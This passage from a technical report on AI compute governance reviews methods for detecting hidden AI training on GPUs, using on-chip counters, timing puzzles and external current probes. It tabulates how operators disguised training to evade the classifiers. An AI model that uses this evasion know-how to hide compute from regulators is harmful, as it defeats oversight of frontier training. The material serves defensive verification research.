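All of these measures can weaken the pattern that a power-based detector relies on, and operators have ordinary commercial reasons to use them. A verifier therefore can't treat smooth power as a sign of either serving or concealment. Energy storage in the rack hides the swings from the building's meter but leaves them in the chips' own power readings, while filler work and built-in smoothing change both.

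## Experiments with the chip's own counters

The NVIDIA Management Library, a standard software interface, provides readings from the on-chip counters of every recent NVIDIA accelerator. Rahman and Tajdari used these readings for the most direct published test of whether such counters can distinguish training from other work. They also disguised training in many ways to see whether their classifier would miss it.

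### Nine readings, once a second

The researchers recorded nine values once per second: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the rates of data sent to and received from the host computer. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the workload. None of them contains code, weights or training data, so a company worried about trade secrets might accept this monitoring more readily than a software inspection.

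The data come from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200:

| Kind of run | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Small image and language models, models with 7 to 70 billion weights divided among chips, LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to look like serving or non-AI work |
| Serving | 352 | Language models with up to 671 billion weights, speech recognition, image generation |
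| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle chips |

The run counts add up, but the paper gives three different totals for the number of distinct workloads: 149, 152 and 162.

The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each. Earlier studies found that the first minutes of a job are the hardest to classify, so longer runs might have been easier to classify. But the classifier may have learned signs of a job starting up, which a verifier would not see in a job that had been running for weeks.

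The researchers divided the readings into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long for the main results, and calculated 166 features for each window. These included levels, such as average power or peak memory use, and measures of change over time, such as how closely each power reading resembles the one a few seconds earlier and whether power rises and falls at regular intervals. A random forest of 400 decision trees then labeled each window as training or not training. A simple linear model reached only 89.8 percent accuracy on the same task, so the readings seem more informative in combination than separately.

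### Accuracy on new runs, programs and chips

The random forest had an accuracy of 98.2 percent, a detection rate of 98.9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on whole runs that they had left out of its training data. This avoids splitting a run between training and test data, a weakness that may have inflated the scores in the MIT challenge.

The paper presents these figures as a baseline for undisguised work. However, the test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all the disguised ones. The 98.2 percent figure seems to describe a classifier trained on examples of each disguise. It also appears to come from a single forest using all 166 features, not the two-stage version described earlier.

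A new program is harder to classify than a new run of a familiar one, so the researchers also trained the classifier with every run of one undisguised workload left out at a time. Accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6 percent, only slightly lower than on new runs of familiar programs, which suggests that the classifier had learned more than patterns specific to particular programs. Shorter windows also made little difference, with accuracy still at 98.15 percent for five seconds of readings, so a verifier would not have to wait long for a first answer.

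The researchers also tested the classifier on each of the nine chip models after training it on the other eight. In the paper's table, accuracy was 100 percent on every model except the B200, where it was 99.8 percent (99.4 percent in the text). These scores are mostly higher than those from training and testing on a single chip model, probably because the other eight models had run many of the same programs. The result is good evidence that a verifier could apply one classifier to a new NVIDIA chip, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would recognize an unfamiliar program on that chip.

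Variety in the training data mattered. A classifier trained on one data center chip was right more than 90 percent of the time on another, but one trained on a consumer chip often fell below 50 percent on data center chips. All nine chip models were NVIDIA products released since 2020. Accelerators from AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon provide similar readings, but the researchers did not test them.

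### What a 3 percent false-alarm rate means

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 chips, of which 100 are training. With a detection rate of 98.9 percent, the classifier flags 99 of those 100. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, it also flags 303 of the other 9,900. Only about a quarter of the 402 flagged chips are training.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common training is:

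| Chips training, out of 10,000 | Training chips flagged | Other chips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In the paper's data, 97.4 percent of flags were correct, but most of the runs were training. A data center reserved for serving should more closely resemble the top two rows of the table. If 100 chips were training, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.11 percent, 28 times lower than measured, for nine in ten flags to be correct.

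The example gives each chip one verdict, but the published rates probably apply to single 30-second windows, of which there are 2,880 a day. If errors were spread evenly, each chip that wasn't training would produce about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier would therefore have to combine many windows before flagging a chip.

Combining windows removes random errors, but it doesn't help if one kind of serving consistently looks like training. Operators run the same serving software on thousands of chips, so one such workload could trigger a flag on all of them. A single inspection might clear the whole group if the verifier could confirm that the chips were running the same program.

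Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the workloads they did not cover. This is a serious gap because large batches move serving toward the intensity of training, as calculated above. The false-alarm rate in a busy commercial data center may therefore be higher than the one they report.

The classifier gives each window a probability that the chip was training, so the verifier can choose the threshold for flagging a chip. A regulator looking for secret training could set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. A cloud company that didn't want to accuse its customers falsely could set a higher threshold and miss more training.

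### Training in disguise

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they devised disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses and retrained it with examples of those disguises. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

The table groups the families from the first four rounds by type. The middle column shows how often the original classifier, trained only on undisguised work, detected the training. The last column shows the results for a classifier trained on other disguises and tested on a family that was not in its training data.

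| Type of disguise | Detected by the original classifier | Detected when the family was new to a retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip is used | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating non-AI work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as serving | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Disguising training on several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |

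The original classifier was highly accurate on undisguised workloads, but it missed most of the training in several families of disguised workloads and all of it in one. Retraining the classifier raised detection to 100 percent for every disguise included in its training data.

A real verifier would also face disguises that nobody had catalogued. On the 18 families in the table, the classifier detected unfamiliar disguises 95.2 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 43 to 87 percent against an adversary who knew how the classifier worked.

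The 95.2 percent average gives each family equal weight, but an operator would not choose a disguise at random. An operator that tried several and kept the best would face a detection rate closer to 59 percent, the lowest in the table. The individual rates are also uncertain, because half of the 20 families contain only one version of the disguise. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for each detection rate, although the overall false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent suggests that the retrained detector didn't succeed simply by flagging everything.

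The results on several chips are the most encouraging for a verifier, since any run large enough to concern a regulator needs many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results to the extra communication between chips. Their nine readings include traffic to the host computer but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between chips in a server, so the classifier must have detected most of this communication indirectly, for example through its effects on power and utilization. The experiments covered four families of disguise on single servers with up to eight chips. No one has repeated them on a cluster of many servers, where the network and the timing of communication differ.

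Disguising training also takes extra computing time. If training takes up only a fifth of each chip's time and the rest goes to idling or other work, the run needs five times as many chip-hours. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this kind of dilution would be uneconomical for the largest models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that some operators would accept a 20 percent increase in cost, but Rahman and Tajdari report only detection rates, not how much each disguise slows training, so it isn't clear which disguises would stay within that increase.

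Some disguises used extra power that the chip's counters didn't measure. On one desktop computer, the researchers recorded power at the wall socket during 49 runs. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. Four families of disguise kept the computer's main processor so busy that this rose to 180 to 230 watts. A data center server has different power overheads, but the test suggests that combining chip readings with an outside meter would catch some disguises that either would miss alone.

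All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard framework for building AI models. The tests did not include custom programs that control the chip at a lower level.

### More detailed counters

Utilization and power give only indirect evidence of which calculations a chip performs. Profilers, which developers use to find slow parts of their software, can count the operations that each small program on the chip performs and the bytes it moves. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses profiler counts to check a model that a chip is serving.

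Rahman and Tajdari report that the system reads 24 counters and identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. Its overhead, mentioned earlier, is 1,200 to 5,300 percent. A one-minute job would therefore take 13 to 54 minutes, which makes continuous monitoring infeasible.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the task as telling families of inference apart. Their code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, shows that the more specific purpose is to check whether a served model is at least, or at most, a declared size. The method works because the number of operations and bytes depends on the number and width of the model's layers. Checking the minimum size could show a cloud customer that the provider had not substituted a smaller model, and checking the maximum could show a regulator that a model did not exceed a limit.

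Xu and colleagues tested the minimum on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, using two consumer chips and an H100. They set the declared size 25 percent above and below the true size and counted how often the system reached the wrong conclusion. Their tests of the maximum included models whose calculations they had restructured to look smaller.

The minimum-size tests used readings taken while a model generated only two tokens. A verifier could therefore take brief samples and avoid most of the slowdown, although an operator who controlled the machine might notice the profiler running and change the workload.

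The repository's tests all involve serving, so they give no detection rate for training. In principle, detailed counts should also help detect training, because the backward pass adds two matrix products per layer that serving doesn't need. A verifier that could see the dimensions and order of each product would have much better evidence than total utilization provides. But this detail would also reveal more about the operator's model, losing some of the privacy that the nine basic readings preserve.

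### Who controls the counters

The main objection to all of these methods is that the operator may control the readings. A classifier cannot detect training if the operator sends it readings recorded during inference.

This is a smaller problem with a cloud tenant, because the provider can usually read the counters without the tenant's help. Except on bare-metal machines, a provider could start using such a classifier now. The results also matter for catching tenants who split a run among several providers, because proposals to do so depend on each provider recognizing training on its own chips.

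A hardware owner has much more control over the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress them. Ansari rates workload classification as deployable today when operators cooperate, but says it needs more engineering to withstand an adversary.

Rahman and Tajdari accept the objection and reply that their results depend on three protections:

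- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitor must get the values from a part of the chip that the owner can't alter. Otherwise the owner's software can simply return false ones.
- **Signed readings.** The chip must sign each set of readings with a key built into the hardware, so that the owner can't replace them on the way to the verifier. Each request would also include a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that an old recording would fail the check.
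- **Verified monitoring software.** The verifier needs proof that the machine is running the approved monitor. An owner could otherwise install a version that labels everything as serving.

These protections would secure the counter readings against forgery but wouldn't make the classifier more accurate. An owner could still try to disguise the workload, and the detection rates above would then apply.

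Counters can be inaccurate even when no one has tampered with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found no published accuracy for the A100's energy counter and assumed a tolerance of 5 percent, based on documentation for much older NVIDIA chips. An error of that size matters a lot for energy accounting but probably less for a classifier that detects periodic patterns in the readings.

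### What exists in late 2026

None of the three protections exists in the form a verifier would need. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant read paths and verified monitoring firmware "do not yet exist". They added that no chip can currently attest to its clock readings, which are among the simplest values in Rahman and Tajdari's list.

Some of the components are commercially available. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced that it was developing an optional service for monitoring large groups of its chips. By May 2026 the service, called Fleet Intelligence, was available free of charge for three generations of data center hardware, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). NVIDIA says a small program on the host computer sends readings to the company's cloud. The service also uses remote attestation, a cryptographic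 check that a chip is genuine and in an expected state. NVIDIA says the monitoring program signs the evidence for this check with certificates stored on the device.

A system for sending chip readings to an outside party therefore already exists, and chips can sign statements about themselves. But those statements cover the chip's integrity, not the readings, which pass through a program on a computer the owner controls. An owner can also decline to use the service. NVIDIA designed it to help customers find faults and save power, so customers have little reason to deceive it.

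Confidential computing, described earlier, is another partial solution. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the protection now extends to the links between chips. But in the case that worries a verifier, the same company is often both the machine's owner and the customer, and it would decide whether a monitor runs inside the protected area.

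Monfared and colleagues cite practical, low-cost attacks on confidential computing and note that NVIDIA treats advanced physical attacks as outside the scope of its design. A government that owns the data center can open the server to attempt a physical attack, while a company that rents chips usually can't.

Ansari compares three ways to build a more trustworthy meter:

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
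|---|---|---|
| Adapt the counters already on the chip | Lowest cost, since the H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and link traffic | Weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters |
| Spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip | No single part to defeat, and 10,000 circuits would add less than 1 percent to an H100's size | Each circuit is physically exposed |
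| Put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the chip | Easier to protect physically | Everything depends on one processor, and its effect on speed is unknown |

He suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and sealed processors where the verifier needs stronger assurance. He cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If development started now, they would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

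O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, including governments, as an open challenge. Ansari thinks the goal should be hardware that reliably shows when someone has interfered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than perfect protection. This is more achievable, but it requires inspectors who can visit the chips and an agreement about what happens when they find signs of tampering.

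Until better hardware is available, a verifier could compare the chip's power readings with an outside meter. In Rahman and Tajdari's desktop test, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each watt the chip reported during undisguised work. The typical error was 38 watts from one second to the next, so this check would catch large false readings but might miss small ones. An owner could still falsify the readings of utilization and memory, which a power meter can't check directly.

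### Testing a chip without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't use the counters. They assume that the owner may have tampered with both the host computer and the chip. The verifier sends the chip a problem and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late. They tested four kinds of problem:

- **Hash puzzles** require the chip to try many inputs until one produces a suitable result. They occupy its general-purpose circuits and memory.
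- **Delay puzzles** are long chains of calculations in which each depends on the one before, so the chip can't speed up a chain by dividing it into parts.
- **Matrix puzzles** use the circuits that do most of the work in AI. The H100 tests used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. One multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations, or at least 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak speed, but the verifier can check the answer with far less work.
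- **Memory tests** require the chip to store a large block of random data. At unpredictable times, the verifier asks for a calculation that uses this data. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to free up memory, the answer takes longer.

The puzzles worked as intended on an H100 and on a T4, a small, older chip. Answers took longer when the chip was also serving a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 GB of random data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the chip's own. Serving a model with 72 billion weights at the same time forced some of the data off the chip, which caused a detectable delay.

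These delays show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles only alongside serving. They report no detection or false-alarm rates and leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

The memory test doesn't rule out large training runs either. Reserving 60 GB of an 80 GB chip leaves 20 GB, enough for the standard training state of a model with about 1.25 billion weights. But 1,024 such chips could split the training state of a model with about 1.3 trillion weights, before counting activations. Such a run might be slow, but the memory test alone wouldn't detect it.

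The probes also burden honest operators. Hash, delay and matrix puzzles must run continuously to be useful, which uses power and slows down serving. Memory tests have almost no effect on speed, but they take up memory that a server would normally fill with weights and KV cache. The hardware fingerprint identifies only the model of chip, so the method also can't show which of two identical chips produced a response.

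The probes would therefore be more useful on chips that the operator declares idle. They would not slow down any legitimate work, and any sign of other activity would contradict the declaration, whether the chip was training or serving.

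## Experiments with a current probe outside the chip

A verifier that can't trust a chip's own readings can instead measure the current going into the chip. The chip's owner can forge counter readings or replay old ones, but the chip still has to draw current for whatever it is doing. If the verifier owns the sensor, the chip's owner can change the measurement only by changing the workload or tampering with the sensor.

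Two studies from 2026 tested this idea on an NVIDIA H200. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier to recognize AI training from the current a chip draws. In November, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested whether a verifier could tell when the current didn't match the work the operator had declared. Kimpson's method needs no examples of training.

### What the probe measures

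Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a loop that clips around a power cable and responds to the magnetic field of the current inside. It works without an electrical connection to the machine or access to the operator's software. It registers only changes in current, so it can't show how much power the chip draws on average. The coil in these studies picked up changes at frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz.

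That range leaves out the rhythm of training steps, because a step on one chip often takes about a second. The researchers recovered the rhythm by computing how strongly the current fluctuated in each 2-millisecond slice. The current fluctuates strongly while the chip computes and weakly during a lull, so the strength of the fluctuations rises and falls with each step.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded for five seconds at a time, taking about 10 million readings per second. They used 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and ran each in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each optimizer update. They recorded each combination ten times, which gave 680 recordings, and made another 250 of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip, for a total of 930. They reloaded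 the model before every run so that earlier work on the chip wouldn't affect the result.

All of the inference was prefill, and the chip processed text in the same batch sizes as in training. This made the test harder in one respect, because prefill is the part of serving that most resembles training. The experiments did not test decode, since the chip never generated a token.

### The optimizer update in the trace

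The forward and backward passes both consist of matrix multiplications. Wang and colleagues could tell them apart in their fine-tuning traces because the forward pass was short and steadily high, while the backward pass was longer and more variable. However, both passes keep the chip busy, as does prefill.

The update is much quieter because it does little arithmetic and depends on memory speed. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on saving memory in training, counts 16 bytes of memory traffic per weight when all the numbers are 16-bit, so updating a model with 14 billion weights moves 224 GB. This takes about 47 milliseconds at the H200's rated memory speed. Real updates can take longer, as *FORGE* reports that a standard version of the update reached only 24 percent of the memory's top speed. At that rate, the same update would take about 0.2 seconds.

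Gargiulo and Kulp found this lull in their recordings and consider it the feature that most distinguishes training. The fluctuations dropped briefly and deeply at each update, then returned when the next forward pass began. Readings taken every tenth of a second could blur a 47-millisecond lull, and the once-per-second counter readings in the previous section would average it out.

The lull also has a distinctive mix of frequencies. More than 98 percent of the signal's power was below 20 kHz in every phase of the work, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. The paper doesn't explain why so little power lies above 20 kHz, but one likely reason is that each small program on the chip runs for tens of microseconds or more, and capacitors on the circuit board smooth out faster changes.

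When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent. That rate captures frequencies up to about 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing, so a verifier could use equipment no faster than an audio recorder. At 16 bits per reading, a day of data from one chip would shrink from about 1.7 TB to 6.6 GB.

Slower sampling might also reduce a privacy risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design, its weights, or the text that users typed, so an operator would have good reason to worry about a foreign inspector's sensor on its power cables. A slower sensor should reveal less, but neither study measured how much someone could learn about the model from a recording.

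### How well the classifier recognized training

The classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the one Rahman and Tajdari used on counter readings. It uses 30 features of each recording, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how regularly the fluctuations repeat. None of these features depends on the absolute size of the current.

On models left out of its training data, the classifier correctly labeled 97 percent of the recordings as training, inference or non-AI. Labeling every recording as training would have scored 55 percent. The classifier's macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the three classes equal weight, was 0.955 out of 1.

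The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. The detection ranges in this table are 95 percent confidence intervals across the 17 models, and the slowdown ranges cover the four models whose speed they measured.

| Type of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on honest work | Detected when new to a classifier trained on the other three | Training speed lost |
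|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing full training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

A classifier trained on some disguises detected three of the four it had not been trained on at least 99 percent of the time. Detection fell below that rate for LoRA mixed with inference, which the paper calls diluted LoRA. LoRA changes few weights, so its updates are short, and the surrounding inference hides them further. The classifier computes its features over the whole recording, so the brief lull during an update barely changes the averages.

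Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects the lull directly by comparing the quietest moment in the recording with the typical level. If the drop is deep enough, the rule also checks that the remaining signal is mostly low-frequency, because an idle chip is quiet too but leaves a different kind of noise. The rule labels a recording that passes both tests as training, even if the classifier labeled it inference. This raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98 percent.

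The researchers wrote the rule to catch this disguise and tested it on the same disguise, so that figure doesn't show how well the rule would work against a new one. They also set the rule so that it wouldn't flag any of the honest inference or non-AI recordings. When they set it using some of those recordings and tested it on others, it caused additional false alarms.

Detection suffered much less from an unfamiliar model than from an unfamiliar disguise. A classifier trained on examples of diluted LoRA from other models detected it on a new model 86 to 100 percent of the time without the extra rule. A verifier would therefore gain more from collecting new disguises than from recording more models.

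### What the disguises cost

When a disguise slows training by 28 to 69 percent, the same training takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart think that even a disguise that doubled the time or the number of chips needed might not deter a government. Each disguise in the table required less than double the chip-hours on at least one of the four models, and throttling did on all four. The counter experiments lacked this kind of measurement of how much a disguise slows training.

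The disguises could lose less time than the table shows. The researchers measured one version of each disguise and didn't search for the one that would lose the least time and still work. They also counted all the inference mixed in with training as lost time, though an operator with real customers could perhaps sell some of that inference.

Diluted LoRA can change only the added weights, a further limitation that the speed figures don't reflect. That may be enough to adapt an existing model, but it seriously restricts a developer trying to train a new one from scratch. Gargiulo and Kulp identify disguises that keep the flexibility of full training as an important subject for future work.

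### Comparison with on-chip counters

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe makes workloads substantially harder to disguise than counter readings do. In their comparison, they cite 98.2 percent as Rahman and Tajdari's average against unfamiliar disguises, but that figure is the study's accuracy on all its workloads, both honest and disguised. The average against unfamiliar disguises was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent including attacks by an adversary who had studied the classifier.

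The correction makes the counters look somewhat weaker, so it doesn't undermine the case for the probe. Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect in both studies. The counter-based classifier detected it 43 percent of the time when the disguise was unfamiliar, and the probe-based one detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time before the extra rule was applied. But the adversary in the counter study designed its version to exploit weaknesses in the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp describe no such tuning, so the two results don't show how well the probe would work against an equally well-informed operator.

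### Checking the declared work

A classifier can fail if the operator invents a disguise that nobody anticipated. Scher and Thiergart hope to avoid this with the baseline recordings of permitted work described earlier. They point out that a classifier built elsewhere has to cope with unfamiliar models and software, and perhaps unfamiliar chips. Such a classifier also leaves the operator many possible disguises, since disguised training only has to look unlike training. If the verifier has recordings of the permitted work on the monitored chips, the disguise has to look like one of a few particular workloads.

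They expect the number of workloads to be manageable because a large share of chips will probably serve a few popular models. The recordings also shouldn't depend much on what the text is about, so inspectors could record a model answering harmless questions, for example about sports, instead of sensitive ones.

Kimpson found no earlier test of this method with sensors outside the chip. He recorded the current of an H200 for 23.4 hours, in long continuous stretches instead of five-second samples, so that he could run the detector as a monitor over time. The recordings cover decode, prefill and idle time, which he treated as the declared work, along with honest training, non-AI programs and training disguised in five ways. One disguise alternated training with declared inference, and another ran the two at the same time. The other three changed how regular the training steps were, padded the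 steps or limited the chip's power.

The detector divides the current into five-second windows and computes 25 features of each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp. It then scores each window with an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data. Each tree in the forest repeatedly splits the windows at a random value of a random feature until every window is separated from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate, so they get higher scores.

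Kimpson built the forest only from recordings of declared work. He set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, at the score that 5 percent of their windows exceeded. The detector flags any window that scores above the threshold. This is called a one-class method because it learns what one class of work looks like and flags anything that looks different.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained disguised training, although it was built without any recordings of training. In recordings from a separate day, it flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows. To prevent alarms over stray windows, Kimpson had the detector raise an alarm only when it flagged several windows close together.

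He then hid 192 episodes of training within declared inference and excluded four that the recording had cut short. The monitor detected all of the remaining 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already active at the start of 47 of them. He counted these as detected only in recordings where the monitor rarely flagged the stretches between episodes, and he calculated the delay from episodes that set off a new alarm.

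All of these episodes alternated with inference. He tested training that ran alongside inference only in separate recordings, where the detector flagged every window.

### The false-alarm rate

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That total is almost entirely idle time:

| Declared work | Hours monitored | False alarms | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
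| Decode | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 per hour |
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 per hour |
| Prefill | 0 | not tested | none |

The monitor raised no false alarms during decode, which is encouraging, but less than half an hour of recording is too little to rule out a false-alarm rate that would make it useless. The upper limit on that rate is about 150 false alarms a day for one chip. The true rate could be far lower, but only longer recordings would show that.

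Even the idle result of one alarm in 8.35 hours would be a burden at scale, because 10,000 idle chips would produce about 29,000 alarms a day. A verifier looking for large training runs could choose to respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, but that wouldn't help much if idle chips tend to set off alarms for a shared reason, such as a software update.

Declared work also changes from day to day. Decode was fairly stable over five days, and the detector flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each at the very start of a run. Idle time varied more. The detector flagged 9 percent of the idle windows from the day used to set the threshold but only 0.1 percent from the test day. The high idle scores from the first of these days raised the threshold, which probably helped keep the false-alarm rate on decode low.

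The gap between permitted and hidden work was also narrow. Most declared windows scored well below the threshold, but the disguised run that was hardest to detect had a lowest score close to it. A somewhat different pair of recordings might have raised the threshold almost to that score. With more varied declared workloads, the detector would have to accept a wider range of behavior, which might include some hidden training.

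### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work that the verifier uses to build the detector and set the threshold. The operator controls the chips during those recordings, so it could influence them. Honest inspectors can also leave something out by mistake. Kimpson altered the reference in several ways and found that the monitor could fail with or without the verifier noticing.

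In a **loud failure**, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work because the reference omits a workload that the chip regularly runs. With a reference made only from decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the declared idle time. That makes it useless, but the verifier can see the problem and record the missing workload.

In a **silent failure**, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on permitted work. One cause is an inconsistent reference. If the verifier sets the threshold using a workload that it left out when building the detector, that workload scores unusually high and raises the threshold, so hidden training falls below it too. In one such test, where nobody had cheated, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

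The monitor can also fail unnoticed if an operator trains while inspectors are recording the reference. The detector may then learn to treat training as normal, or the threshold may rise above the scores that training produces. Kimpson found that a small share of training in the reference could be enough to hide some kinds of later training, while other kinds remained visible. Permitted work also sets off fewer alarms after such contamination, so the monitor can appear to have improved.

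A verifier can reduce these risks in several ways:

- **Witnessed recording.** Inspectors need to be sure that no training takes place while they record. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors with access to the code might have to live on site with restricted communication, because of the secrets they would see.
- **Several sessions.** When Kimpson built a small reference from one decode run, it flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent from the rest of the same run. Recording over several days captures more of the normal variation.
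- **Permitted work held back for testing.** Before relying on the monitor, the verifier can try it on recordings of declared work that aren't in the reference. This reveals most omissions, although a threshold that is already too high can hide them.
- **Known training as a test.** The verifier runs training on the chip and checks that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of known training, while the monitor with the inconsistent reference flagged 0.17 percent, so one test run would have exposed the fault.

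The last test isn't conclusive either. Ordinary training looks very different from inference, so a damaged monitor may still detect it when it can no longer detect disguised training. Kimpson recommends test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The verifier therefore still needs examples of disguised training, even though the detector doesn't use them.

He compares the problem to one in nuclear disarmament. An inspector can confirm that a warhead matches a template without learning its design, but first has to establish that the template came from a real warhead. Inspectors witnessing the recording face a similar difficulty, because they have to know what code the chip is running.

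### What an alarm means

The classifier raises an alarm when it classifies the chip's work as training, but an alarm from the one-class monitor shows only that the chip is running something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, while a classifier he had trained for comparison raised no lasting alarm. A higher score from the monitor doesn't make training more likely either, since hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored about the same.

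Whether this is a weakness depends on the rules. If an agreement requires the operator to declare everything it runs, an undeclared physics simulation is a discrepancy that inspectors should look into. A cloud provider can't ask its customers to do that, because they start new programs all the time and don't have to say what they are. A classifier is more useful to the provider if its false alarms are rare.

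Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An anomaly starts a procedure to find out why the readings differ, but it doesn't establish that a country has broken its obligations. Scher and Thiergart have a similar process in mind, which could also end with inspectors adding a new permitted workload to the reference. They leave open how often inspectors could investigate an alarm and how much access they would get.

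Neither kind of alarm shows that a model has changed. The one-class monitor flagged every window of a run that performed all the steps of training and then discarded the updates. This may not matter much in practice. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* excludes such decoys from its threat model because an operator that wants to hide training gains nothing by creating false evidence of it.

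A classifier has a different problem, which is that permitted work may happen to resemble its examples of training. Kimpson used the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp published to rebuild two versions of their classifier. One had learned only from honest work, while the other had also learned from disguised training. He then applied both to his own recordings and compared them with his monitor's detector and with a classifier trained on the chip he was monitoring:

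| | One-class detector | Classifier trained on the same chip | Published classifier, honest work only | Published classifier, with disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a flag means | Undeclared work | Training | Training | Training |
| Hardest hidden run flagged | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Declared decode flagged | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill flagged | 0.6% | 4% | 2.4% | 100% |

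The published classifier trained on disguised workloads caught all the training that ran alongside inference, but it also flagged every window of declared prefill. The version trained on undisguised workloads flagged little prefill but missed one hidden run completely. A verifier could not have predicted either result from the published accuracy figures. Operators often reserve chips for prefill, and the first classifier might flag all of them.

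The failure is surprising because all the inference in the original data was prefill. A plausible explanation is that the disguised examples had shifted the classifier's decision boundary. Disguised training looks a lot like inference, so a classifier that learns to detect it may start to label some inference as training. A high detection rate on disguised training therefore means little unless the same classifier's false-alarm rate is also measured on the operator's own permitted work.

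The comparison is an imperfect test of the published method because Kimpson sampled the current more slowly and filtered it differently. On the original recordings, his rebuilt version was right 91 percent of the time, compared with the 97 percent that Gargiulo and Kulp reported. The prefill figures for the two detectors trained on his own chip are also inflated, because both had that prefill run in their training data.

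The classifier trained on the same chip did almost as well as the one-class detector. As a monitor, it also found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of decode. Its weakest result was 76 percent, on a run with irregular training steps. The similar performance of the two methods suggests that having recordings from the monitored chip may matter more than which method is used. The one-class detector has the advantage that it can be built without labeled examples of training, honest or disguised.

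A verifier could also reverse the method and learn only what training looks like. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a one-class check that uses power readings from Llama training as its reference. Readings from training Qwen models, which weren't used to build the check, were close to this reference, and readings from inference were further away. Such a check could help confirm that an operator is carrying out a declared training run. It is less suited to finding hidden training, because the operator would only need to make its run look different from the reference.

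### From one card to a data center

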